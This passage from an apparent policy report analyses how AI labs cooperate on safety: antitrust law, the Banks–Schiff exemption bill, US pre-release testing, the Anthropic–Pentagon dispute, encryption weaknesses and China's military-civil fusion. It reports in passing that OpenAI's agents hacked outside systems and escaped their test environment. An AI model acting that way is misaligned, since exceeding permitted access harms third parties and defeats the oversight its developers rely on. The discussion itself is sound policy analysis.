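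OpenAI has the best claim to have slowed down at its own expense. After the incident, it paused one stage of training on the latest models it meant to release, put on hold its largest planned training run of that type, and moved staff to security and safety work. It reported significant costs and delays. However, OpenAI was repairing defences that had just failed and was worried about what its upcoming Astra model might be able to do. A developer acting only in its own interest might well have done the same. By mid-November, OpenAI was selling a later version of Astra.

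### Whose interests the rules would serve

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain, often by keeping out smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made a related accusation in September when he called the leading American labs a "cartel". Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

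Karpf has a similar suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion about government. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For instance, the government would make every lab adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He believes Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which took place in November. Karpf wants more public enforcement, including by agencies that could already hold the companies liable for harm.

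Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. In November he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also conceded that a safety-minded company influences others more when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This explains why he wants both to lead and to slow down, but rivals might still be right to suspect a slowdown that left Anthropic in front.

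Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on how it works. An equal limit on everyone's speed would favour the leader, but a waiting period that starts when a company builds a much stronger model would fall first on whoever is ahead. OpenAI was about a week behind Anthropic in November, so a 60-day wait could have let it take the lead if the rule had applied only to the first company to reach a given level. If "much stronger" meant stronger than a company's own previous model, companies that were behind would have to wait too. Altman and Musk supported the proposal, which suggests that rivals did not regard it as a trap, although they risked little by endorsing a plan that was unlikely to become law soon.

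The capture objection is stronger against the Standards Authority because its founders would help decide which models count as frontier models and who may audit them. Smaller developers fear having no say in rules that later apply to them. The working group expected to exempt many of these developers at first, so the rules would initially burden mainly the founders. But the exemption could repeat a weakness of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which left out some of the least careful developers.

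Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. That would be a reasonable answer to both Sacks and Karpf if the body were also independent of the labs, but the Authority's planned founders are the three labs it would judge first.

### How much the incident changed

The incident clearly increased the sharing of safety work. OpenAI published lessons that its rivals can use and let outsiders read its agents' reasoning, and it later joined Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators. Common standards are still only planned. No labs are publicly known to have agreed with each other to slow down, although the heads of four of them had endorsed the idea.

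Some of this might have happened anyway, because the incident seems to have strengthened demands that people were already making. Anthropic had called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Washington was discussing a body like FINRA before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors as much prominence as the incident. The White House had told the labs to settle on standards themselves.

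The incident did little to weaken the reasons for racing. The attack gave labs more reason to fear an accident, but a lab that slowed down alone would still lose customers to its rivals, and Anthropic now has shareholders who expect it to grow. This roughly matches the models, which predict that when fear of an accident rises but rivalry stays strong, developers share lessons that barely hurt their competitive position long before they slow down.

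Five months may be too short to judge the Standards Authority. Nuclear utilities took about nine months after Three Mile Island to found INPO, with a presidential commission urging them on, and the AI labs' target of early 2027 would be slightly faster. The powers the founders choose will matter more than the date. If they let the Authority hold back a model that one of them is ready to sell, they will have accepted a limit that none of them has yet accepted from the others.

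## Competition law and the proposed safety exemption

Labs may be unwilling to promise one another that they will hold back a finished model, and such a promise might also be illegal under US competition (antitrust) law, which restricts what competitors can agree on. Congress could make much more cooperation possible by changing the law if that is the main obstacle. But if the labs lack the motive to cooperate, an exemption would do little for safety and might shield them from competition.

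### How courts treat agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains the two standards that courts apply. Some agreements, such as those that fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

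Greater safety doesn't easily count as a benefit of this kind. In 1978 an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article whose writers advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law, concludes that public safety arguments fare badly even under the rule of reason.

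Customers and competitors, as well as the government, can sue a company that misjudges what competition law allows. If a customer or competitor wins, the company normally pays three times the damage it caused.

### From publishing a test to delaying a release

A lab that publishes a test for dangerous behaviour on its own initiative runs almost no legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. For the same reason, OpenAI could pause some of its own work in August without worrying about antitrust law.

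Labs need some agreement to exchange incident reports, and courts would probably judge it under the rule of reason. The benefit is easy to show, since a lab that hears of a fault can look for it in its own models. But a report may also reveal what an unreleased model can do or when it will go on sale, and competitors who know each other's plans may compete less hard. Labs can reduce this risk by leaving out commercial details or sending the reports through an outside body.

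An agreement on a minimum safety standard is riskier, because it governs how each lab behaves. Industries often set standards, usually lawfully, but a standard can also keep competitors out. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, steel companies had packed a meeting of the association that writes a widely used electrical safety code to vote down plastic pipes for wiring. The Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. AI labs would be at greater risk if they also agreed not to do business with anyone who ignored their standard, since courts sometimes treat joint boycotts as illegal per se.

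Suppose several labs agree to hold back their next models for 60 days. This resembles an agreement between oil producers to pump less oil. In both cases customers get less than competition would have given them, and each company can keep selling what it has without fear that a rival will undercut or overtake it. The labs would have a better reason, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider it. Felstead thinks a court could easily see a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, though much would depend on the exact terms.

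Even OpenAI's charter promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival might have broken competition law. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that it also promised to assist the rival, which would presumably have to consent. That consent could turn a unilateral decision into an agreement to limit output.

The same difficulty affects cooperation with the government. A recent executive order asked developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Just Security notes that some labs might be willing to allow more time if their rivals did too, but that they could not safely agree to do so.

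European law has a similar prohibition but a more explicit exception. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty permits an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a 2023 regulation that exempts many joint research agreements in advance. For competitors, this exemption generally applies only up to a combined market share of 25 percent, which the largest labs together might exceed, and it does not cover agreements that simply limit output. The EU's AI Act also obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, so labs don't need an agreement with one another to take these steps.

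### Does the law hold the labs back?

Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Two years later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that his company, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver for their joint safety work. Both positions are reasonable. Lehane was describing work already under way, and labs can do a lot together before their cooperation resembles a restriction on output. Miller also believes, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room than the debate about a waiver suggests.

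According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty alone deters companies from cooperating, even in ways a court would allow. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in her company's model that probably affects a competitor's too has to ask her company's lawyers before calling the competitor. The lawyers must study the facts and have little to gain by approving the call. A busy researcher may not bother to ask. Small companies have fewer lawyers, and start-ups don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

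The government has done little to reduce this uncertainty. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the more lenient rule of reason and limits damages, but it excludes agreements to restrict output.

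Federal antitrust law generally does not apply to conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that states could use this rule to give AI companies another way to coordinate on safety.

American labs' response to distillation by Chinese developers is the best evidence that competition law discourages cooperation. The labs have a strong common interest in stopping distillation, and a lab gives up very little by helping another detect it. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole is not a neutral witness, because the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption, but it is hard to see why else they would neglect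 this shared interest.

Competition law is a real obstacle to joint delays, but it explains much less of the other behaviour that has disappointed advocates of sharing. It did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's models in 2025. Felstead suggests that they may have tested only public models for fear of regulators, but a wish to protect commercial secrets would explain this equally well. The law also gives a lab no good reason to refuse tests by the British government's institute, which is not a competitor, or to withhold or delay its own finished safety papers. Nor does it prevent a lab from slowing down alone.

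### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a companion bill in the House. It would exempt cooperation aimed at six risks:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
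2. AI substantially helps someone to make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes people to lose control of it.
4. People become much less able to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system.
5. AI improves itself, or helps other AI to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
6. Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, either on behalf of one of the four countries or in a way that could lead to the other harms.

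Companies could exchange information about these risks and help each other with software, staff or data. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, but only after sending the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The bill would cover a report on agents that escaped their test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It would probably not cover a report that a chatbot encourages users' delusions, one of the problems that the 2025 cross-tests looked for.

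In court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce one of the six risks, with at most an "insubstantial part" of its action serving another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. Even if the companies met these conditions, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them by showing that their agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

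The bill follows a 2015 law that exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information about cyberattacks. The agencies had already said in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits. Just Security concedes that the 2015 law may not have changed much about what was legal. Its main benefit was to make companies more certain that sharing was legal.

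Schiff and Banks emphasise Chinese data theft more than accidents. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, Banks calls AI a race that America "can't afford to lose". That argument can be consistent with a bill that lets American labs slow down. If one American lab sells a new model widely, Chinese developers can distil it even if the other American labs hold theirs back. A joint delay might therefore protect the American lead, and labs could agree to it out of rivalry with China even if they didn't fear an accident.

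On July 13, the two senators proposed adding an earlier, narrower version of the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation (Congressional Record, 2026). That version would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The version they introduced ten days later would also protect the agreement to delay, and it names distillation in its description of foreign theft.

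The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In September an unnamed person told Bloomberg (republished in Claims Journal) that the exemption was now part of the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured its place there earlier in the year. But the House and Senate can still drop a provision when they negotiate. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that each chamber released a version of the defence bill on December 8. Congress had not yet passed the bill, so the exemption would not have covered labs that agreed on a delay then.

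### Safety or collusion?

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to protect themselves from competitors. This suspicion makes economic sense. Labs might want a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe, because it would save each of them some of the cost of training new models and let them earn money from their current ones for longer.

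Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this suspicion. If each firm loses as much from its rival's progress as it gains from its own, the two firms gain nothing overall by racing, and they can sustain a slowdown no matter how small the danger is. The slowdown would still deprive their customers of better products. A lab's willingness to slow down with its rivals is therefore weak evidence that it fears an accident.

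Smaller companies could suffer more than customers. Large labs might agree on tests that only they can afford. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are especially exposed because they can't monitor how people use their models or withdraw them later. If the large labs agreed that every developer must be able to do both, they would exclude open-weight models. They might sincerely believe this was necessary, but it would also remove some of their cheapest competitors.

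The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that would remain illegal. However, the bill explicitly bans these practices only in the exchange of information and assistance. The clause on joint delays has no such ban, and it covers limits on the use of AI in general, not just the companies' own models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI and also rent computing power to other developers. They could arguably agree not to host a competitor's open-weight model and call this a limit on its deployment. A court might well find that they had failed the exclusive-purpose test, but the competitor would first have to learn of the agreement, and the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret.

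According to Just Security, abuse is highly unlikely because companies would have to prove their motives and the government could intervene. But that burden of proof could also weaken the exemption, because a lab that fears an accident and also profits from a delay would struggle to show that safety was its exclusive purpose. A cautious lawyer might still advise such a lab not to sign an agreement.

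The case for protecting the exchange of safety information is strong, because such exchanges can do a lot of good and the bill bans the most obvious abuses. Joint delays need tighter rules. Felstead proposes allowing restrictions on output only through a transparent process, with a time limit and review. The bill requires a notice but sets no time limit, and companies would not have to wait for approval. Congress could add a time limit, extend the ban on boycotts to joint delays, and make public at least the fact that each agreement exists. Smaller developers could then challenge a delay that served mainly to keep them out.

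## How the US government shapes cooperation between American labs

The US government decides which agreements between labs are legal. It also buys their models, tests them before release and, in late 2026, reportedly asked two labs to pause a line of research. The leading American labs are all private companies, but these actions can still change what a lab gains or loses by cooperating with its rivals.

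### The military contract dispute

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was the only company supplying the Pentagon with AI for classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). Its terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

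Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

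This label stops military contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains. The department had wanted them to stop contracting with Anthropic altogether. Semafor reports fears that this would make the company "an industry pariah" and drive away civilian customers too.

On the day of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and he asked the department to offer every lab the same terms. But OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful purposes that Anthropic had refused, and its limits relied heavily on existing law and department policy. A few days later, after much criticism, it amended the contract to more explicitly rule out intentional surveillance of Americans.

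Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to hold out together and refuse the same two uses. They argued that the department was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

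An example with invented numbers shows why each lab's expectations of the others matter. Suppose two labs want classified work worth 100 and the department needs at least one of them. If both insist on limits, the department accepts the limits and each lab gets half the work. If only one insists, it gets no work and suffers a penalty P, while its rival gets everything. If both give in, they again split the work. A lab that gives in also loses R because its reputation suffers and staff leave.

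If its rival holds out, a lab does better by giving in when R is below 50. If its rival gives in, that threshold rises to 50 + P. Without a penalty, the two thresholds are the same, so the lab doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. If P is 30, the thresholds are 50 and 80, and a lab whose R is 60 should hold out only if it expects its rival to hold out too. The penalty has created a stag hunt, in which it helps if employees tell each lab whether the other plans to hold out.

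The department rewarded the lab that broke ranks, since OpenAI gained classified work just as Anthropic was losing it. This raised the advantage of exploiting a rival's restraint, one of the factors Askell and colleagues list as affecting cooperation. But OpenAI said it had kept the limits, so it may have won the work more by being flexible about wording than by giving up the limits themselves.

The department also punished Anthropic inconsistently. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, is part of the Department of War. Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed a report in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's most advanced model, though Reuters could not verify it. If the department needs the best model, it cannot easily cut off the company that makes it.

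### What the courts have decided

The department used two laws against Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them.

| Law | Court | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal district court in California | Blocked the label in March; ruled for Anthropic in August |
| 2018 supply chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the label in April; upheld it 2–1 in September |

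The California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court majority in Washington disagreed about the motive, finding that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential and not because Anthropic supported AI regulation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

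In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018. The label upheld in Washington stands until a rehearing.

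The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a national security risk, noting that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Safeguards that block dangerous requests can therefore count against a lab that wants military work, which gives its rivals a reason not to adopt similar ones.

The department's position has some justification. Anthropic and the government had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation that was already under way, and commanders don't want to have that argument during an operation. But the department could have simply bought from someone else. By also penalising Anthropic through its own contractors, the department made it riskier for every lab that was watching to insist on limits.

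So the government made it harder for labs to keep common limits on how customers use their models, but it doesn't seem to have stopped them from sharing safety work. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were working together on safety while Anthropic was still fighting the department in court.

### Testing before release

Anthropic's Mythos also changed how the government dealt with unreleased models. After the company announced it in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks to warn them that the model could find weaknesses in the world's software. The White House prepared an order on testing such models before release. On May 21, Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

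Trump signed an order after all on June 2. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, a shorter period than some in the industry had expected (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Participation is voluntary. Trump's hesitation shows that a state's rivalry loss can weigh against safety even in a purely domestic measure, since he judged a test of American models partly by how it might benefit China.

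The administration intervened before it had worked out the details, asking OpenAI in late June to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

On August 4 officials presented a testing framework at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieces together from the order, other reports and people familiar with the process how it is supposed to work:

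1. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, using benchmarks that may be classified. Covered models are closed, meaning that the developer does not let others download them. They must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the government has defined neither of these terms clearly.
2. The developer hands over a version that is nearly ready to launch, up to 30 days before release.
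3. Officials from several parts of the administration review it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. The developer's own employees have limited access to the model during this time.
4. "Trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. The government has not named them.

The limit on employees' access matters because a lab could otherwise use a new model internally while the public waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden head start makes pacing fragile. Keeping staff away from the new model during review removes only some of that advantage, because the model is almost finished when the lab submits it and staff may have been using earlier versions for months.

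A common review period also helps labs that would like to take more time but fear losing customers, because if every lab waits 30 days, none falls behind. But a lab that opts out of a voluntary scheme can launch a month earlier, and if the rules are secret, its competitors cannot easily check whether it had a good reason. Secrecy around state programmes usually causes problems between countries, but here it makes checking harder between companies in the same country.

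Smaller labs object that the large ones learned the rules in private. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and companies that make them don't know whether they could submit one. Some observers think being left out helps these companies catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has, in effect, approved. Excluding open-weight models would also exclude the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, though an American review could hardly have bound their developers.

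Critics with different politics dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objected that rules to protect the public cannot work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency, whose decisions outsiders could question, to oversee frontier AI.

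Secret rules are also easier to apply unfairly. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the order gave the NSA's director so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" it against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Anthropic still welcomed the order. It may have judged that staying out would look worse, or that the government would find it harder to call its models a risk after testing them.

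The government may play a larger role than the word "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares this arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, labs that appear to cooperate out of self-interest may be doing so partly in obedience to the government.

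The labs' response to British testing supports this interpretation. In September, weeks after the White House meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly declined to let the British government's institute test their new models. A lab that wanted outside testing because it feared an accident should have welcomed both American and British testing. The labs may have had other reasons to refuse the British, but the American government has much more power over them.

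The framework increased what labs share with the government, but it is less clear whether it increased what they share with each other. A government that tests every lab's models can see when a problem in one lab's model also affects another's, and could pass on a warning without revealing whose model it came from. This would help because labs are reluctant to expose their weaknesses to competitors, but there is no public evidence that officials do it.

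### The White House accord

Trump tried a more public approach on September 29, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

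Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
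4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

As Basu notes, The New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer addresses this kind of failure by letting people take warnings directly to the directors, bypassing the executives. But the directors still owe their positions to the company's owners.

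This is sensible safety management, but it involves little cooperation. In all four layers, information about a lab's models ends up with its own board. Nothing requires a company to tell a competitor or a regulator what its auditors found. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and if they share anything because of the accord, it will probably be at those meetings.

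These meetings include participants that earlier arrangements left out. xAI, which did not sign the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information and got a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, is a party to the accord. The president of the United States can evidently get a careless lab to join talks more easily than its competitors can. He can also reduce the legal risk of taking part. A presidential invitation gives no immunity from competition law, and a company's customers could still sue, but a company that meets its rivals at the president's request has less to fear from his Justice Department.

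The government could have done much more with this influence. The plan for a federally supervised standards body had stalled when Huang and Zuckerberg objected, which left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to plan the Standards Authority on their own. Both men then signed the accord, which has no supervisor and probably would not have gotten all six signatures with one.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though its text allows for future laws or regulations. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A state can bind all its firms at once, but here the US government brought the companies together and left them to trust each other to comply.

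### Weaknesses in encryption

The government became more directly involved when the labs' models began to threaten encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. At first Anthropic published what it found, and in July its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks found with the help of Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

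Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, later made more serious discoveries. They found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet and reported them to the government. VandeHei writes that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, believed they could plausibly break this encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so.

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. On December 8 the NSA disputed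 these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

On December 2 the agency had publicly urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. It is designed to withstand quantum computers, and its different mathematics does not have the weaknesses the labs found. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, issued a statement in support (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

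Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that described several restrictions but did not announce a pause. The two companies had tightened security around their most capable models and limited access to their findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

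Each lab gives something up by doing this. An important result in cryptography brings prestige, and Anthropic had published such results in July and on November 30. A model that refuses to help with attacks is also less useful to legitimate security researchers. If the labs act together, neither loses those customers to the other, though both could lose them to a less scrupulous developer.

Self-interest explains these restrictions well. Both labs depend on encryption to protect their models and their customers' data, so an attack that one lab's model made possible could hurt the other badly. The restrictions also limit only one dangerous capability and leave the labs free to compete on everything else, which may be why two close rivals could accept them.

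The government helped by letting each lab report its discoveries to officials rather than to its competitor. Neither company needed to show the other its methods, and nothing in the statement suggests that either did. Officials who heard from both could see that the two labs had independently made similar discoveries, which strongly suggests that others could too. The labs also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

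The government's involvement may have hindered sharing in other ways. Cryptographers outside the labs and the government cannot examine the findings or help work out how far the weaknesses extend. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones and could exploit a weakness that nobody else knew about. In this case, however, it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, and the weakness is of little use to the agency once people upgrade their systems.

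### Would slowing the research help?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She agrees that researchers must disclose dangerous findings carefully, so that people have time to protect their systems, but she does not accept slowing down discovery.

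Goldwasser has two main reasons. First, people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard and failed to break it, so less research means less knowledge of which methods are safe. Second, nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of labs. Slowing American research does not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness, and it might leave defenders unaware of it for longer. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

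Two labs found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her second point. If two American labs can do the mathematics, a Chinese lab with slightly weaker models may soon be able to do it too. The findings also gave the government grounds for its warning, which a pause in the spring might have prevented.

Officials who fear theft can reply that an adversary might steal a discovery long before it could make one itself, and that research the labs never do cannot leak. Replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and governments takes years, and spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the code. Even a short delay in breaking it would protect some of that data.

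Which side is right depends largely on how far behind foreign labs are. If they are years behind, theft is the main danger and a pause gives defenders valuable time. If they are only months behind, defenders gain little time and know less than they would if research had continued. The reported request to keep a small team at work is a middle option that would let some research continue with fewer people to steal from, but it would also leave the NSA with a large say in who learns the results.

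## China's military-civil fusion and state control of AI developers

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it could at least challenge the government in court. A Chinese developer that refused its own armed forces would have much less protection, because of China's policy of military-civil fusion and the state's wider powers over every company. A foreign lab with a safety method to share must therefore ask whether it can help a Chinese developer without also helping the Chinese military.

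### Origins and working parts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy's origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, wanted state-owned arms makers to help the economy by producing civilian goods. As the country grew richer, his successors became more interested in what civilian industry could do for the armed forces. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it a central part of his defence policy.

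Cost is one of the attractions of military-civil fusion. *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, a 2019 Strategy Bridge article by the analyst Elsa Kania, explains that Party leaders studied how military spending had overstretched the Soviet Union. They usually kept increases in their own defence budget to 10 percent or less, so they needed other ways to modernise.

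Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a formal national strategy in 2015, and a Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion has directed it since January 2017. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has a separate science and technology commission that pays for research and looks for useful commercial products. Provinces and cities carry out much of the policy through industrial parks and investment funds.

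The policy and the laws that support it work in five main ways, with uneven results:

1. Procurement: civilian firms can compete for military contracts that once went to state-owned arms makers. For major weapons, the state-owned firms still face little competition.
2. Shared laboratories: companies and defence groups do research together. Baidu, a search company that develops AI, set up a laboratory for military command systems with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. Kania described this as an exception among the leading technology companies.
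3. University research: the armed forces fund work at civilian universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing, for instance, has studied how people and machines can fight together.
4. State investment: by 2019, officials had announced funds worth an estimated hundreds of billions of renminbi. It was hard to tell how much of this they had invested, let alone what it had achieved.
5. Legal duties: a 2017 law obliges every organisation and citizen to assist the state's intelligence work, and another from that year requires cooperation with the security services.

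The state also funds developers for reasons other than defence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes leading Chinese developers that keep operating at a heavy loss with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The committees argue that Beijing wants cheap Chinese models to spread abroad and make other countries dependent on them. A developer can therefore have a state shareholder without doing military work.

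The legal duties apply even to companies that take no state money. They concern intelligence and security, so they do not in themselves require a company to build weapons, but a company would find it hard to argue this with the security services.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

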